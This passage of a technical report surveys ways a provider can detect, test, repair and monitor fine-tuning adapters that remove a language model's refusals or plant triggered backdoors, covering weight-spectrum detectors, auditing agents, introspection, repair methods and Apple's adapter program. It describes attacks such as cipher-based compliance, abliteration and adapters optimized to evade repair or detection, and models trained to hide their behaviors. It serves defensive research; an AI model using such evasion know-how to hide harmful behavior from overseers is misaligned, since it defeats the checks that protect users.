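energy share = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = 45/50 = 0.9

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ≈ 0.56, where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂)

Entropy is low when one direction dominates. With two singular values, it reaches its maximum of 0.69 when they are equal. Doubling every number in the update would double its size without changing its directions or these three summaries.

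The same calculations work for real adapters. A LoRA update of rank 16 has at most 16 nonzero singular values, however large the matrix.

### Detecting backdoors

A backdoored adapter could pass every refusal test and still comply with harmful requests whenever its maker includes the trigger. Behavioral testing is weak against such backdoors, so weight inspection would be especially useful.

Most of the studies report AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful adapter above a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect detector scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a detector that ranks every pair wrongly scores 0.

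Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a separate detector for each of three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each model, they trained 400 benign adapters on eight ordinary datasets and 100 adapters with backdoors, using two triggers. Each detector uses an adapter's updates to four attention matrices in layer 21. It measures each update's size, largest singular value, concentration, entropy and kurtosis (how extreme its most unusual entries are). A logistic regression then turns these 20 numbers into a score.

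The detectors made no mistakes on 50 new benign and 50 new backdoored adapters per model. However, the new adapters shared triggers and some datasets with the training examples. Fifty benign adapters are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags 6% of benign adapters would still make no errors on 50 of them about one time in 20.

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, separated every backdoored adapter from the clean ones with a single number calculated from the weights. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter for prompt injections (text that tries to hijack an AI system), and the backdoor made the filter approve any prompt that began with a certain phrase. The number is the standard deviation of the update's size across the adapter's 196 matrices, adjusted for their dimensions. All 30 backdoored adapters scored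 higher than all four clean ones, and calculating the score took less than a second on an ordinary processor.

The gap between the two groups was small, though. The four clean adapters scored between 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.052 × 10⁻⁴, and the backdoored ones between 1.062 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.119 × 10⁻⁴, so the gap is only about a third as wide as the spread of the clean scores. Lelle set the threshold at the highest clean score, which a fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding. The observed false-alarm rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is low. The clean adapters were also all trained on the same data, whereas a provider's honest customers would bring very different data.

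Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was a weak clue to a backdoor and that concentration, entropy and kurtosis were better. In Lelle's adapters, size was the best clue and most measures of concentration were nearly useless. The two studies differed in tasks, triggers and matrices, so both findings could be right, but if they are, a provider has no general signature of a backdoor to look for.

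### Detecting refusal removal

An adapter that simply removes refusals has no trigger and may leave different traces. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) came closest to testing this, with 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ten healthy adapters were trained to imitate answers that people had preferred in a public dataset. Eight harmful ones were trained on pairs of answers with the labels reversed, so that training rewarded the more harmful answer. Six others were trained on reversed helpfulness labels. Most of the rest were made by writing a direction into the weights, without training.

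On average, models with the harmful adapters complied with 26.6% of 330 harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for models with the healthy ones. A detector that used the size, singular values and directions of the adapters' weight updates classified all 11 test adapters correctly. Across 24 adapters, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance.

These results look promising, but the comparison is seriously flawed because all the healthy adapters learned by imitating answers, while the harmful ones learned from pairs. The detector may therefore have learned to recognize the training method. It also rated the adapters trained on reversed helpfulness labels as almost certainly bad, although they complied with only 15.3% of the harmful requests. Comparing adapters trained on the two kinds of reversed labels is fairer, because Paul used the same method and settings for both.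 The detector separated those perfectly too, but on only five test adapters.

A provider most needs to distinguish training on harmful answers from the same kind of training on harmless ones. Safe-FedLLM's probe did this in federated training, but Paul's adapters don't provide a test of it.

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tested whole models, so its results are relevant to adapters made of whole layers. The test set had 57 public models without refusals, most of them made by deleting refusal directions from the weights, and 37 benign variants such as ordinary fine-tunes. Hurtado's weight measure is the largest singular value's share of the energy, averaged over two kinds of matrix in the middle third of the layers. With a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 90% of the models without refusals and 22% of the benign ones. When Hurtado set the threshold using other model families,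 these rates fell to 72% and 11%.

The measure responds to any change that one direction dominates, whether or not the change is harmful. Hurtado strengthened one model's refusals until it declined every harmful test request, and the model still received the maximum score of 1.0. An offsite provider that relied on this measure might therefore reject an adapter that made its model safer. Hurtado needed a second measurement, based on the model's internal activations, to tell this change from a harmful one. That measurement requires running the model. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) proposes a method that also requires this.

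### Screening image-model adapters

Running an image adapter to test whether someone made it to produce child sexual abuse material could itself create illegal images. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for a signal in the weights. They used only harmless stand-ins, mainly the apparent age of people in synthetic face images.

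Their main test used 957 adapters for the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, covering seven categories such as faces, birds and textures. They took only u₁, the main output direction, from each of 16 matrices. A simple classifier identified the category with an AUROC of 0.976. Among 300 face adapters, another classifier distinguished adults, youths and children with an AUROC of 0.993. When given 627 adapters on unrelated subjects, this second classifier did not confidently assign any of them to an age group.

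The design avoids the flaw in Paul's comparison. Africa and colleagues varied the rank, learning rate and optimizer at random, then checked whether these settings could be inferred from u₁. They could not, so the classifier must have detected something about the subject. Direction was more informative than size, with an AUROC of 0.979 for u₁ and 0.850 for the Frobenius norms. Paul's detector likewise gave measures of direction about 30 times as much weight as measures of size.

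Detection was weaker when a trigger word concealed an adapter's subject. In 60 adapters that had learned age only in connection with such a word, the AUROC for age fell to 0.83, although it remained 0.96 for the child category. The tests also used stand-ins for the real target, so they do not show how well the method would work on it.

A detector that recognizes an adapter's subject matter might not distinguish adapters that remove refusals from harmless ones. A hospital's adapter and a malicious one could both involve drug overdoses. They differ in whether they make the model answer requests it should decline.

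### New attacks, recipes and models

A provider can't know how a user trained an adapter, so it needs a detector that works on unfamiliar cases. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on such cases, mainly using the Llama 2 7B adapters from a public library of 13,300. Its detector summarizes the singular values separately for each attention head (a parallel unit in an attention layer). The paper compared this detector with PEFTGuard, which takes the raw updates as input. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that PEFTGuard had achieved nearly perfect accuracy on the same library.

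Pitzalis and colleagues trained the detectors on three of four kinds of backdoor and tested them on the fourth, leaving out each kind in turn. Z-PEFT had an average AUROC of 0.94 and PEFTGuard 0.84. A version of the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues that used only five numbers instead of 20 scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. In a related test, it scored only 0.41 to 0.64 on three kinds that were in its training data, so the novelty of the backdoors can't be the main reason for its low score. Pitzalis and colleagues used a different base model than the detector's original test and had updates for only two of the four attention matrices, and either change might have lowered its scores.

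The table compares AUROC on familiar adapters with AUROC after one condition changed.

| Detector | What changed | Familiar adapters | New adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitzalis and colleagues | Kind of backdoor | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Pitzalis and colleagues | Rank of the update | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| Pitzalis and colleagues | LoRA variant that adjusts ranks during training | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Lelle | Base model, from Qwen 1.5B to Qwen 7B | 1.00 | 0.65 |
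| Lelle | Base model, from Qwen 1.5B to Llama 1B | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Paul | Harmful adapters made by direct editing, not training | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Africa and colleagues | Source of the bird pictures | 0.96 | 0.77 to 0.85 |

A detector that scores far below 0.5 tends to approve the harmful adapters and flag the benign ones. Paul's score of zero may exaggerate this problem, because the directly edited adapters made the model produce gibberish, and no attacker would want to use them.

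Lelle tried other statistics on Qwen 7B, but none worked well. The best had an AUROC of 0.70 and caught nine of 19 backdoored adapters without flagging any of the four clean ones. On Llama 1B, the average size of the updates separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. This is weak evidence because Lelle tried many statistics, and even a meaningless one would perfectly separate two groups of three, in either direction, one time in ten.

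Thresholds carry over even less well than rankings. Lelle's threshold for rank-16 adapters missed all three backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones at rank 32. With a new threshold for each rank, the statistic perfectly separated backdoored from clean adapters at both ranks. Pitzalis and colleagues avoided this problem in their accuracy calculation by setting the threshold from the true number of backdoored adapters, which a provider wouldn't know.

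These tests also provide little evidence about attackers who adapt to the detector. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who does not adapt, and Pitzalis and colleagues did not test one who does. An attacker who knows about a detector may do better against it, as later work found for PEFTGuard and Hurtado found for the model audit.

### How many flags would be right

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful adapters are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 adapters, of which 1% are harmful, and its detector catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the benign ones:

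true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 9,900 × 0.02 = 198

Only 95 of the 293 flags, about a third, are correct. With the error rates of Hurtado's weight measure at its 0.5 threshold, only 90 of 2,268 flags, about 4%, would be correct.

Nobody knows what share of adapters submitted to an offsite provider would be harmful. Africa and colleagues provide only indirect evidence, from a large public platform for image adapters. Among 13,224 adapters with detailed training records, 22, or about 0.2%, combined two features typical of a hidden trigger. Harmless adapters can also combine these features, and a malicious uploader can omit the records, so the true share could be lower or higher. If 0.2% of the 10,000 adapters in the example were harmful, the detector would give 19 true alarms and about 200 false ones.

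As with Safe-FedLLM's probe, the flags are better suited to choosing adapters for further testing than to rejecting them. In the original example, the provider could closely examine the 293 flagged adapters instead of all 10,000. Five of the 9,707 unflagged adapters would be harmful, or about one in 1,900, compared with one in 100 before screening.

All of this depends on knowing the false-alarm rate. To be reasonably confident that it is below 2%, a provider would need to test about 150 benign adapters without a false alarm. Those adapters would also have to resemble the ones its customers submit.

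### Inspecting adapters from an emulator

Offsite tuning removes several of the obstacles that defeated these detectors. The provider chooses the base model and the adapter's layers and rank, and can refuse any file in another format. The provider also has a trustworthy copy of the original weights, which Hurtado's audit requires and a platform that hosts strangers' models may lack.

The provider can also give every user the same starting adapter, which might help with larger models. In Lelle's tests on Qwen 7B, the random seed affected the score more than the backdoor did. The seed set the adapter's starting weights, the order of the training data and the choice of poisoned examples, so a shared starting adapter would remove only part of this noise.

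A provider building a probe would train benign and harmful reference adapters on its own emulator, and it may not need many. In the image study, AUROC was about 0.87 with three training adapters per category and leveled off near 0.97 with 80. Refusal removal could be harder to detect and require more adapters.

The reference adapters would have to cover many training methods and settings. For each method, the collection should include both benign and harmful adapters, so that the detector can't succeed by recognizing the method alone. It should also include adapters likely to cause false alarms, such as those trained on overdose notes and those that strengthen refusals. The provider could then leave all adapters made with one method out of the detector's training set and test the detector on them. I expect that score to predict performance on real submissions better than a score on familiar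 methods would.

Most of the detectors described here take LoRA updates as input, which makes them harder to apply to whole-layer adapters. Subtracting the original weights from the trained layers also gives an update, but each matrix in it can have thousands of nonzero singular values instead of 16. Thresholds for concentration or entropy would need to be recalibrated.

The adapter's position may matter more for detection than its format. Hurtado's measure uses the middle third of the model. In one backdoored Qwen adapter, Lelle traced the backdoor's effect mainly to MLP matrices in roughly layers 14 to 25 of 28. A user of the original offsite method changes none of those layers, so a harmful adapter would have to work differently and might leave different traces. Detection may still work in layers near the output, because Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found backdoors much easier to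 detect in layers 21 and 27 than in layers 3 and 9. Designs such as ScaleOT, which spread the adapter through the model, would also give a detector more layers to examine.

Even a detector trained on the provider's own emulator can only estimate what an adapter will do in the full model, because some of the adapter's behavior may not carry over.

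## Tests of the merged model and repair after merging

A provider can install an adapter in a copy of the full model that outside users can't reach, then send it requests and examine the answers. Because this behavioral testing uses the full model, it doesn't require a collection of labeled adapters or an estimate of how much carries over from the emulator. Its main weakness is that it covers only the requests the provider thinks to send.

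### Testing a sealed copy

The provider would start by sending the merged model a few hundred harmful requests, such as the 330 in HEx-PHI, a public test set covering 11 categories. It should disguise some requests, for instance as coding tasks, to catch the kind of damage that the careful-work adapters did. It would then send ordinary requests, including harmless ones on alarming subjects such as overdoses. The answers show whether the model still works, and whether it has stopped refusing harmful requests or can no longer answer coherently.

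The provider would send the same requests to the unmodified model, which will also give some harmful answers. If h₀ is the unmodified model's rate of harmful answers on n requests and h₁ is the plug-in model's rate, the rise and its approximate standard error are

d = h₁ − h₀

SE = √[(h₀(1 − h₀) + h₁(1 − h₁)) / n]

Suppose the unmodified model gives 13 harmful answers to 330 requests and the plug-in model gives 33. The rise is 6.1 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But honest training can also cause a rise of this size. To set a threshold for rejection, the provider could train its own adapters on harmless data and choose a rise that few of them exceed.

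The provider has to test the full model because that model will answer requests. An adapter might weaken the full model's refusals without affecting the emulator's, and if compression erased the emulator's refusals, testing the emulator can't show whether an adapter weakens refusals. Testing the emulator too is still worthwhile, because if an adapter makes it comply while the full model still refuses, someone may have attempted an attack that didn't transfer. The provider could then test that adapter more thoroughly and watch the user's later submissions.

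A model with a backdoor can pass the whole test, and sending 33,000 requests instead of 330 wouldn't help unless one of them contained the trigger. The user can also run similar tests on the emulator first and submit only an adapter that passes.

### Auditing agents

An AI agent can choose its own tests and follow up on suspicious answers. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 access to a fine-tuned GPT model, the original model and the training data. The agent could question both models, run HEx-PHI, write code and change the benchmark to suit a suspected attack. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

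The researchers tested eight harmful fine-tunes:

- two that taught the model to comply under a particular system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request)
- two that taught it to answer harmful requests in a cipher
- one that hid a few harmful examples among 99% ordinary data
- one trained on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly in general
- one that put the same insecure code behind a trigger
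- one trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model

They also tested five benign fine-tunes and audited each of the 13 models 20 times with each set of tools. With all the tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the harmful fine-tunes at a false-alarm rate of 1%. An offsite provider can't run the same audit because it never sees the training data. The table shows how much access to that data mattered.

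| What the agent could use | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions and standard benchmark | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Egler and colleagues don't report a result for the questions and the benchmark combined but without the data. The data helped so much because it showed the agent how to trigger the harmful behavior. For instance, the agent could learn a cipher from a few examples and use it to send a harmful request.

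These figures probably understate how well testing would catch a careless attacker. The researchers chose attacks whose training examples look harmless individually, so that they would pass a provider's data screen. An offsite attacker is free to use openly harmful examples, which tend to also stop the model from refusing harmful requests made in plain language. A careful attacker would still use a trigger or cipher to get past the behavioral test.

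The false-alarm rates are rough estimates because each set of tools had only 100 benign audits, covering just five models. A 1% rate is a single false alarm. Some high scores for benign models were also partly justified. For example, a model tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very helpful.

A basic audit with questions and training data cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning. When a final agent reviewed ten earlier audits and investigated further, the detection rate with no false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4%. Those audits also used the training data, and ten audits that all lack the trigger would probably miss the same backdoor.

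An offsite provider could recover a little of the missing information by asking users for the system prompt and request format they plan to use. It could then test the plug-in model in that format and refuse requests in any other. This would block attacks that depend on a special system prompt, but not attacks triggered by a phrase hidden in an ordinary request.

### Asking the model what it learned

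Another way to find a hidden behavior is to make the model describe it. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behavior such as playing down fire risks. They trained one LoRA adapter that made each copy describe its own behavior when asked. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) had earlier used the same basic idea. A provider could add such an adapter to any plug-in model built on the same full model, without seeing the user's data.

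The researchers tried it on nine models that complied with harmful requests in a cipher, although its training had included no ciphers and no removal of refusals. Another program condensed the answers into five guesses about each model's behavior. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of trials, and seven of the nine models had at least one trial with a right guess. The answers described the models' willingness to comply but never mentioned the cipher.

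The 57.8% can't be compared directly with the much lower 19.4% that the auditing agent achieved with the benchmark alone, because the two numbers measure different things. All nine models were harmful, and the 57.8% comes without a false-alarm rate. Shenoy and colleagues warn that the adapter often invents behaviors, especially ones it saw in training. A confession is therefore a reason to run more tests, but not to reject a customer.

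The method also did well on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviors and were trained not to admit them. An investigating agent identified 59% of the behaviors with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The original *AuditBench* (2026) study found that success varied greatly with how a model had been trained, and that the best tools for questioning a model beat those that read its internal activations.

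### Comparing the model before and after

A provider can also look for traces of hidden training in the model's activations and outputs. The simplest comparison runs both models on ordinary text and averages the change in their activations at some layer:

δ = average(h_plug-in − h_original)

Applying the model's output layer to δ turns it into a ranked list of words. If the user trained the model to bring up whales, "whale" should be near the top. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), an AI agent used such differences to work out what a model had been fine-tuned to do. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models' output probabilities instead. However, it cites an argument that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to detect.

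Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared these methods on five backdoors in a model with four billion weights. One backdoor, which they trained in two ways, made the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger word. For each of the resulting six settings, they also trained a version to behave like the original model whenever the trigger was absent, giving 12 settings in total.

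The best method started from the weights, as the detectors in the previous section do, but translated the change into words:

word scores = U J u

Here u is a main output direction of the weight change, J is an estimate of how the remaining layers would transform u, and U is the matrix that turns final activations into word scores. This method did not need the trigger or the training data, and it ranked a word related to the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings.

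A provider couldn't reject adapters on this basis alone, because the researchers knew which words to look for. They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and for one version of the harmful-compliance backdoor, words about refusing showed up in the control as well. In that case the method had detected training on sensitive prompts, and an honest hospital might train on such prompts too.

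Attackers could evade each type of comparison. A backdoor trained to leave no trace on ordinary text evaded the activation and output methods but not the weight method. The weight method failed when the researchers reordered a layer's internal units, which changes the weights but not the model's behavior. In offsite tuning, attackers could still do this with whole-layer adapters, but it is harder if the provider accepts only LoRA updates, because reordering thousands of units changes a matrix far too much for a rank-16 update to express.

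*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for a task with poisoned training, using only the models' outputs. It assumes that the auditor's list of candidate tasks includes the poisoned one, which is a strong assumption when the user's data is secret.

### Translating an adapter into a safer one

A provider could repair every adapter with the extra safety training that worked in federated experiments. Another option is neural weight translation, which Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) proposed in *You Snooze, You Lose*. It changes the adapter's weights directly and requires no training on each new adapter.

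The researchers made pairs of adapters in eight fields, such as medicine and law. One adapter in each pair learned from the field's data alone and the other also learned from safety examples. They then trained neural networks to predict the safer adapter's weights from the other's. A cautious network T₁ makes small changes and an aggressive network T₂ makes large ones. A third network looks at simple statistics of each LoRA matrix W and chooses a mixture:

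W_repaired = (1 − g) T₁(W) + g T₂(W)

With g = 0.25, for example, the repaired matrix is three parts cautious and one part aggressive.

Across seven models with up to 72 billion weights, the repair cut the rate of harmful answers from about 70% to 13%. Accuracy on questions from the adapters' own fields fell by 3.7 percentage points on average, close to the 2.8 points lost by adapters trained with safety examples from the start. Using only the aggressive network lowered accuracy by 23 points. The repaired models' answers were about 88% similar to the originals.

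The repair was less effective on 14 adapters that the researchers downloaded from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The rate of coherent harmful answers across these adapters fell from 49.2% to 34.9%. It fell from 63% to 16% for an adapter that gives risky financial advice, and from 80% to 42% for one made to remove refusals. The rate rose for two of the 14, by 4 and 6 percentage points, so a provider should repeat the behavioral test after any repair.

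The result for the refusal-removing adapter shows that translation can add some refusals, but not that it can undo an attack on a model that already had them. The adapter's maker designed it for a chat model, but Arazzi and colleagues ran it on a base model, which had no refusal training to remove. An adapter for correcting errors in scanned text also started at 80%, which suggests that much of the harm came from the base model. To test whether translation can undo such an attack, an offsite provider would have to train new translation networks for its own chat model.

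It is also unclear whether the public adapters still performed their tasks as well as before, because the researchers did not check this. The share of empty or nonsensical answers to ordinary questions stayed at 6.1%, and the answers became slightly longer.

An attacker who had the translation networks could defeat them. The researchers optimized an adapter so that translation would turn it back into the harmful original, and the repaired model then answered 85% of harmful requests, compared with 2.5% without this optimization. Offsite tuning would make such an attack much harder, though perhaps not impossible, because the provider can keep both the networks and the repaired adapter secret and let the user see only the plug-in model's answers.

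### Projecting updates toward safe directions

Projection is an older and simpler repair. *Safe LoRA*, a method from 2024, measures what safety training changed by subtracting the base model's weights from the chat model's:

V = W_chat − W_base

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

‖V‖ is the overall size of V. Multiplying a LoRA update ΔW by C strengthens the parts that write in directions chat training changed a lot, relative to the rest. The method replaces ΔW with CΔW in layers where the two point in very different directions, and keeps the other layers' updates unchanged. An offsite provider normally has the weights from before and after chat training, so it could do this in seconds.

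In the original tests, Llama 2 7B failed to refuse 95.8% of harmful requests after training on 100 harmful examples. Projection reduced this to 3.0%, the same as before training. When the training data also included 1,000 dialogues to summarize, projection reduced failures from 45.5% to 8.8% and lowered the summary score only from 50.7 to 49.8.

Newer results are much worse. When Arazzi and colleagues applied the method to their adapters, harmful answers fell only from 71% to 54%. Two later methods that also use a safety-trained model as a reference reduced them from 54% to 47% and 44%. The researchers suggest that no single direction could repair all the adapters. In their pairs of adapters, the changes that made adapters safe in different fields were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028.

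That explanation may not apply fully to offsite tuning. The newer test of *Safe LoRA* used base models, which had no existing refusals for the method to preserve, whereas an offsite provider would start from a chat model. But the two later methods did start from chat models and removed less than a fifth of the harmful answers. These comparisons also come from the developers of a rival method. Projection takes little compute, so a provider could try it, but they can no longer rely on the 2024 figures to predict how well it would work.

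### Adding a constitutional adapter

A provider could leave the user's adapter unchanged and add a second one that pushes the model toward safer behavior. The constitutional adapters described earlier are candidates. Lowet and Kurzeja got their best results by subtracting the careful-work adapter from the constitution adapter, which removes side effects common to both. In offsite tuning, the combined weights would be

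W = W₀ + ΔW_user + α(ΔW_constitution − ΔW_careful)

where α sets the strength of the defense. In attacks spread over a long conversation, the difference adapter improved the model's defense by about 30 percentage points, compared with about 15 for the constitution adapter alone. Written safety instructions lost their effect when long passages of text separated them from the harmful request, but the adapters didn't.

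At normal strength, the defense raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points and made the model somewhat worse at coding and using software tools. The model's performance on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed. The provider can lower α for trusted users and raise it during a suspicious conversation, without retraining.

The main experiments did not combine this defense with a harmful adapter. The directions learned in related adapters were largely unrelated to the refusal direction, so the defense may not depend on the mechanism that a refusal-removing adapter attacks. But the user's adapter could also change the activations that the constitutional adapter responds to, so the effect of adding the two updates may differ from the sum of their separate effects on the model's behavior.

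### Monitoring answers in use

The provider still hosts the plug-in model, so it can check every request and answer. This may let it catch backdoors that passed all earlier tests, because an attacker has to send the trigger to use one. If the model then writes working instructions for a fraud, a filter can block them without knowing the trigger.

Ciphers are harder to filter because the filter may not be able to read the answer. The provider could block text that looks encoded, but one cipher that the auditing agents faced hides words in ordinary-looking poetry. A monitor that reads activations may help. *Watch the Weights* takes the main output directions of the weight change and flags a request if the model's activations line up with them unusually strongly. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests in tests on backdoored models, with false alarms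 on fewer than 1% of other requests. At 100,000 requests a day, a rate just under 1% would produce nearly 1,000 false alarms.

Monitoring takes away some of the privacy that attracts users to offsite tuning. A hospital can keep its training records in-house, but each new note it asks the plug-in model to process goes to the provider. An automatic filter that deletes the text after checking it adds little to that exposure. Storing flagged conversations for staff to read adds much more, and a hospital that discusses overdoses would probably have many flagged. The provider could agree in advance on how long it keeps flagged text and who may read it. It could also let the hospital's staff review the text first, but this works only if the provider trusts the hospital.

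### Cost and coverage

| Measure | Cost to the provider | What it covers | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | About $1 for a basic audit in 2025, more for a thorough one | Open loss of refusals, but few triggers or ciphers | Delay and occasional wrong rejection |
| Repair | Dozens of adapter pairs to train a translator, then about nine minutes per adapter on a seven-billion-weight model; almost nothing per adapter for projection | Some harm in adapters that no test has flagged, with uneven results | Some lost skill or more refusals |
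| Output monitoring | A check on every request for as long as the model is in use | Triggered behavior when it occurs, but not every encoded answer | Less privacy and some blocked answers |

Testing should come first because it takes few resources and leaves honest users' adapters unchanged. It should catch most accidental damage, since an honest user has no reason to hide anything behind a trigger. Repair makes most sense when an adapter causes a small or uncertain loss of refusals and rejecting it would be excessive. If an adapter clearly removes refusals, rejecting it is safer than repairing the merged model, which may still answer 42% of harmful requests afterward.

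Monitoring is hardest to replace when the user is malicious and skilled, but that is also when a provider knows least about what to look for. None of the three measures affects the emulator.

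## Evidence from deployed adapter programs and public adapters

There seems to be no public record of a company offering offsite tuning with an emulator commercially. Companies have shown some interest in the method. Several of GradOT's developers work at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, but Yao and colleagues mention no product. In 2026, three years after the method appeared, Zhong and colleagues still called it "a promising paradigm".

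Companies that customize models for customers usually do the training themselves. Wu, Guo and colleagues report in *Model-based Large Language Model Customization as Service* that current services typically require users to upload their data. A Google Cloud white paper on Vertex AI described such an arrangement. Google's machines load the frozen model and the customer's data, then train and store an adapter that only that customer can use. Google therefore never has to install an adapter from an unknown training run. Wu and colleagues propose that customers upload a model trained on their data instead of the data. A provider that agreed to this would have to accept a model from an unknown training run, as in offsite tuning.

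The closest known commercial case is Apple's adapter program, which let outside developers train adapters for the language model built into Apple's devices.

### What Apple gave developers

Apple opened this model to outside apps in 2025. Apple (2025) describes it as having about three billion weights, compressed to two bits each. It is meant for tasks such as summarizing text, not for use as a general chatbot. Developers could teach it a new skill by training a rank-32 LoRA adapter.

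Developers used a toolkit that any member of Apple's developer program could download after accepting its terms. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, the toolkit contained files for a specific version of the model, along with code for training, testing and packaging adapters. Training ran on the developer's own Mac or Linux machine. Apple suggested 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one.

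Developers had about as much freedom as a user in offsite tuning. They could choose the data, the learning rate and the number of training passes, and rewrite the training code. The only code they had to leave unchanged was the export code, so that the finished adapter would fit the model. An adapter trained on harmful examples would have had the same format as any other.

The adapters' size would not have been much of an obstacle either. Each was about 160 megabytes, or about 80 million numbers if the file used two bytes per number. That is more than 100 times as many as needed to edit the refusal direction out of Llama 2 7B.

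The toolkit also included a small draft model, which was meant to speed up answers, not to serve as an emulator. In a technique called speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few words and the main model checks the guesses, which is faster than having the main model produce every word in turn. Developers trained the adapter on the main model first and could then train the draft model to match the adapted model. In the standard form of this technique, the main model rejects guesses that don't fit its own predictions, so a badly trained draft model slows the answers down but shouldn't change their content.

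### Permission, terms and review

Developers needed Apple's permission to include adapters in a released app, but not to train or test them locally. Someone who wanted harmful answers only for their own use could have trained an adapter and run it on their own computer without asking. This resembles the emulator route in offsite tuning.

For apps released to the public, Apple left adapter testing largely to developers. On the toolkit page, Apple told them to design their own evaluations, including for AI safety, and the training data format had special fields for improving safety. The page doesn't describe any testing of finished adapters by Apple. Apple reviews apps before it sells them, but that is not the same as testing an adapted model with hundreds of harmful requests. Users also downloaded adapters separately, so a reviewer who looked only at an app's main files would have missed them.

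Apple's contract restricted what adapters could be used for. In the October 2025 version of its developer agreement, Apple (2025) defined an adapter as something that fine-tunes the model for a purpose permitted by Apple's acceptable-use requirements. The current version keeps that definition and also requires developers to "maintain reasonable guardrails" in support of those requirements. Apple also applies its app review guidelines to files that an app downloads later.

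These terms give Apple grounds to act against a harmful adapter it knows about, but they don't help it find one. They may also have gaps. For example, the agreement bans "backdoors" as a type of malicious code that could damage software, data or networks, and it is unclear whether that covers a model that has learned to give fraud advice after a trigger phrase.

Apple's other protection is knowing who its developers are. AppleMagazine's *Apple Developer Program License Agreement Changes After WWDC26* (2026) reports that Apple already verifies accounts and legal entities, and that the June 2026 agreement newly requires developers to answer questions about identity. An offsite provider could make similar checks without seeing any private training data. These checks would discourage users who expect harm to be traced back to them, but would do little about accidental damage or users with stolen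 identities.

### Filters while the app is running

Apple's software also screens prompts and answers as people use an app. These filters are separate from the model's own refusals, and early test versions blocked a lot of harmless text. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, one developer reported that the filters rejected any news article about someone dying. Another, who was working on uses for camping, reported that they blocked more than half of the prompts. A third reported that they blocked a question about the capital of France but allowed questions about the capitals of fictional countries, until a later test version fixed the problem.

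An Apple employee replied that apps could turn off the filters for tasks like summarizing news, with caveats about when this was appropriate. The employee also warned that the model itself might still refuse.

A refusal-removing adapter would target that second layer of protection. According to *Foundation Models Custom Adapter Reference*, an independent guide for programmers, an app can load an adapter and choose a filter setting in the same step. An app that combined such an adapter with the relaxed setting might have had little protection left. Nobody seems to have published a test of this combination, so it is unknown how much the relaxed setting would have let through.

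An offsite provider will probably face the same pressure to relax its filters, for example from a hospital that processes notes on overdoses. It would be safer to grant exceptions only after the plug-in model has passed a behavioral test with the relaxed filters in place.

### How Apple's program differs from offsite tuning

| | Offsite tuning | Apple's program |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider trains on | A weakened stand-in for the model | Files for the model itself |
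| Where the adapter acts | A few layers at each end, in the original method | Throughout the model |
| Who puts the adapter into use | The provider | The developer, through an app |
| Where the adapted model runs | The provider's servers | The devices of the app's users |
| What can catch harmful answers | Filters and monitoring on the provider's servers | Filters on the device |

The first difference matters most because Apple's developers trained on the same version of the model that their users would run, so their adapters did not have to transfer from an emulator. If a developer's adapter had removed the model's refusals, that would have been ordinary harmful fine-tuning. It would not be evidence of whether an adapter trained on an emulator keeps its effect in the full model.

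This also made honest safety testing easier. An Apple developer could send harmful requests to the adapted model before releasing it, whereas an offsite user can test only the emulator.

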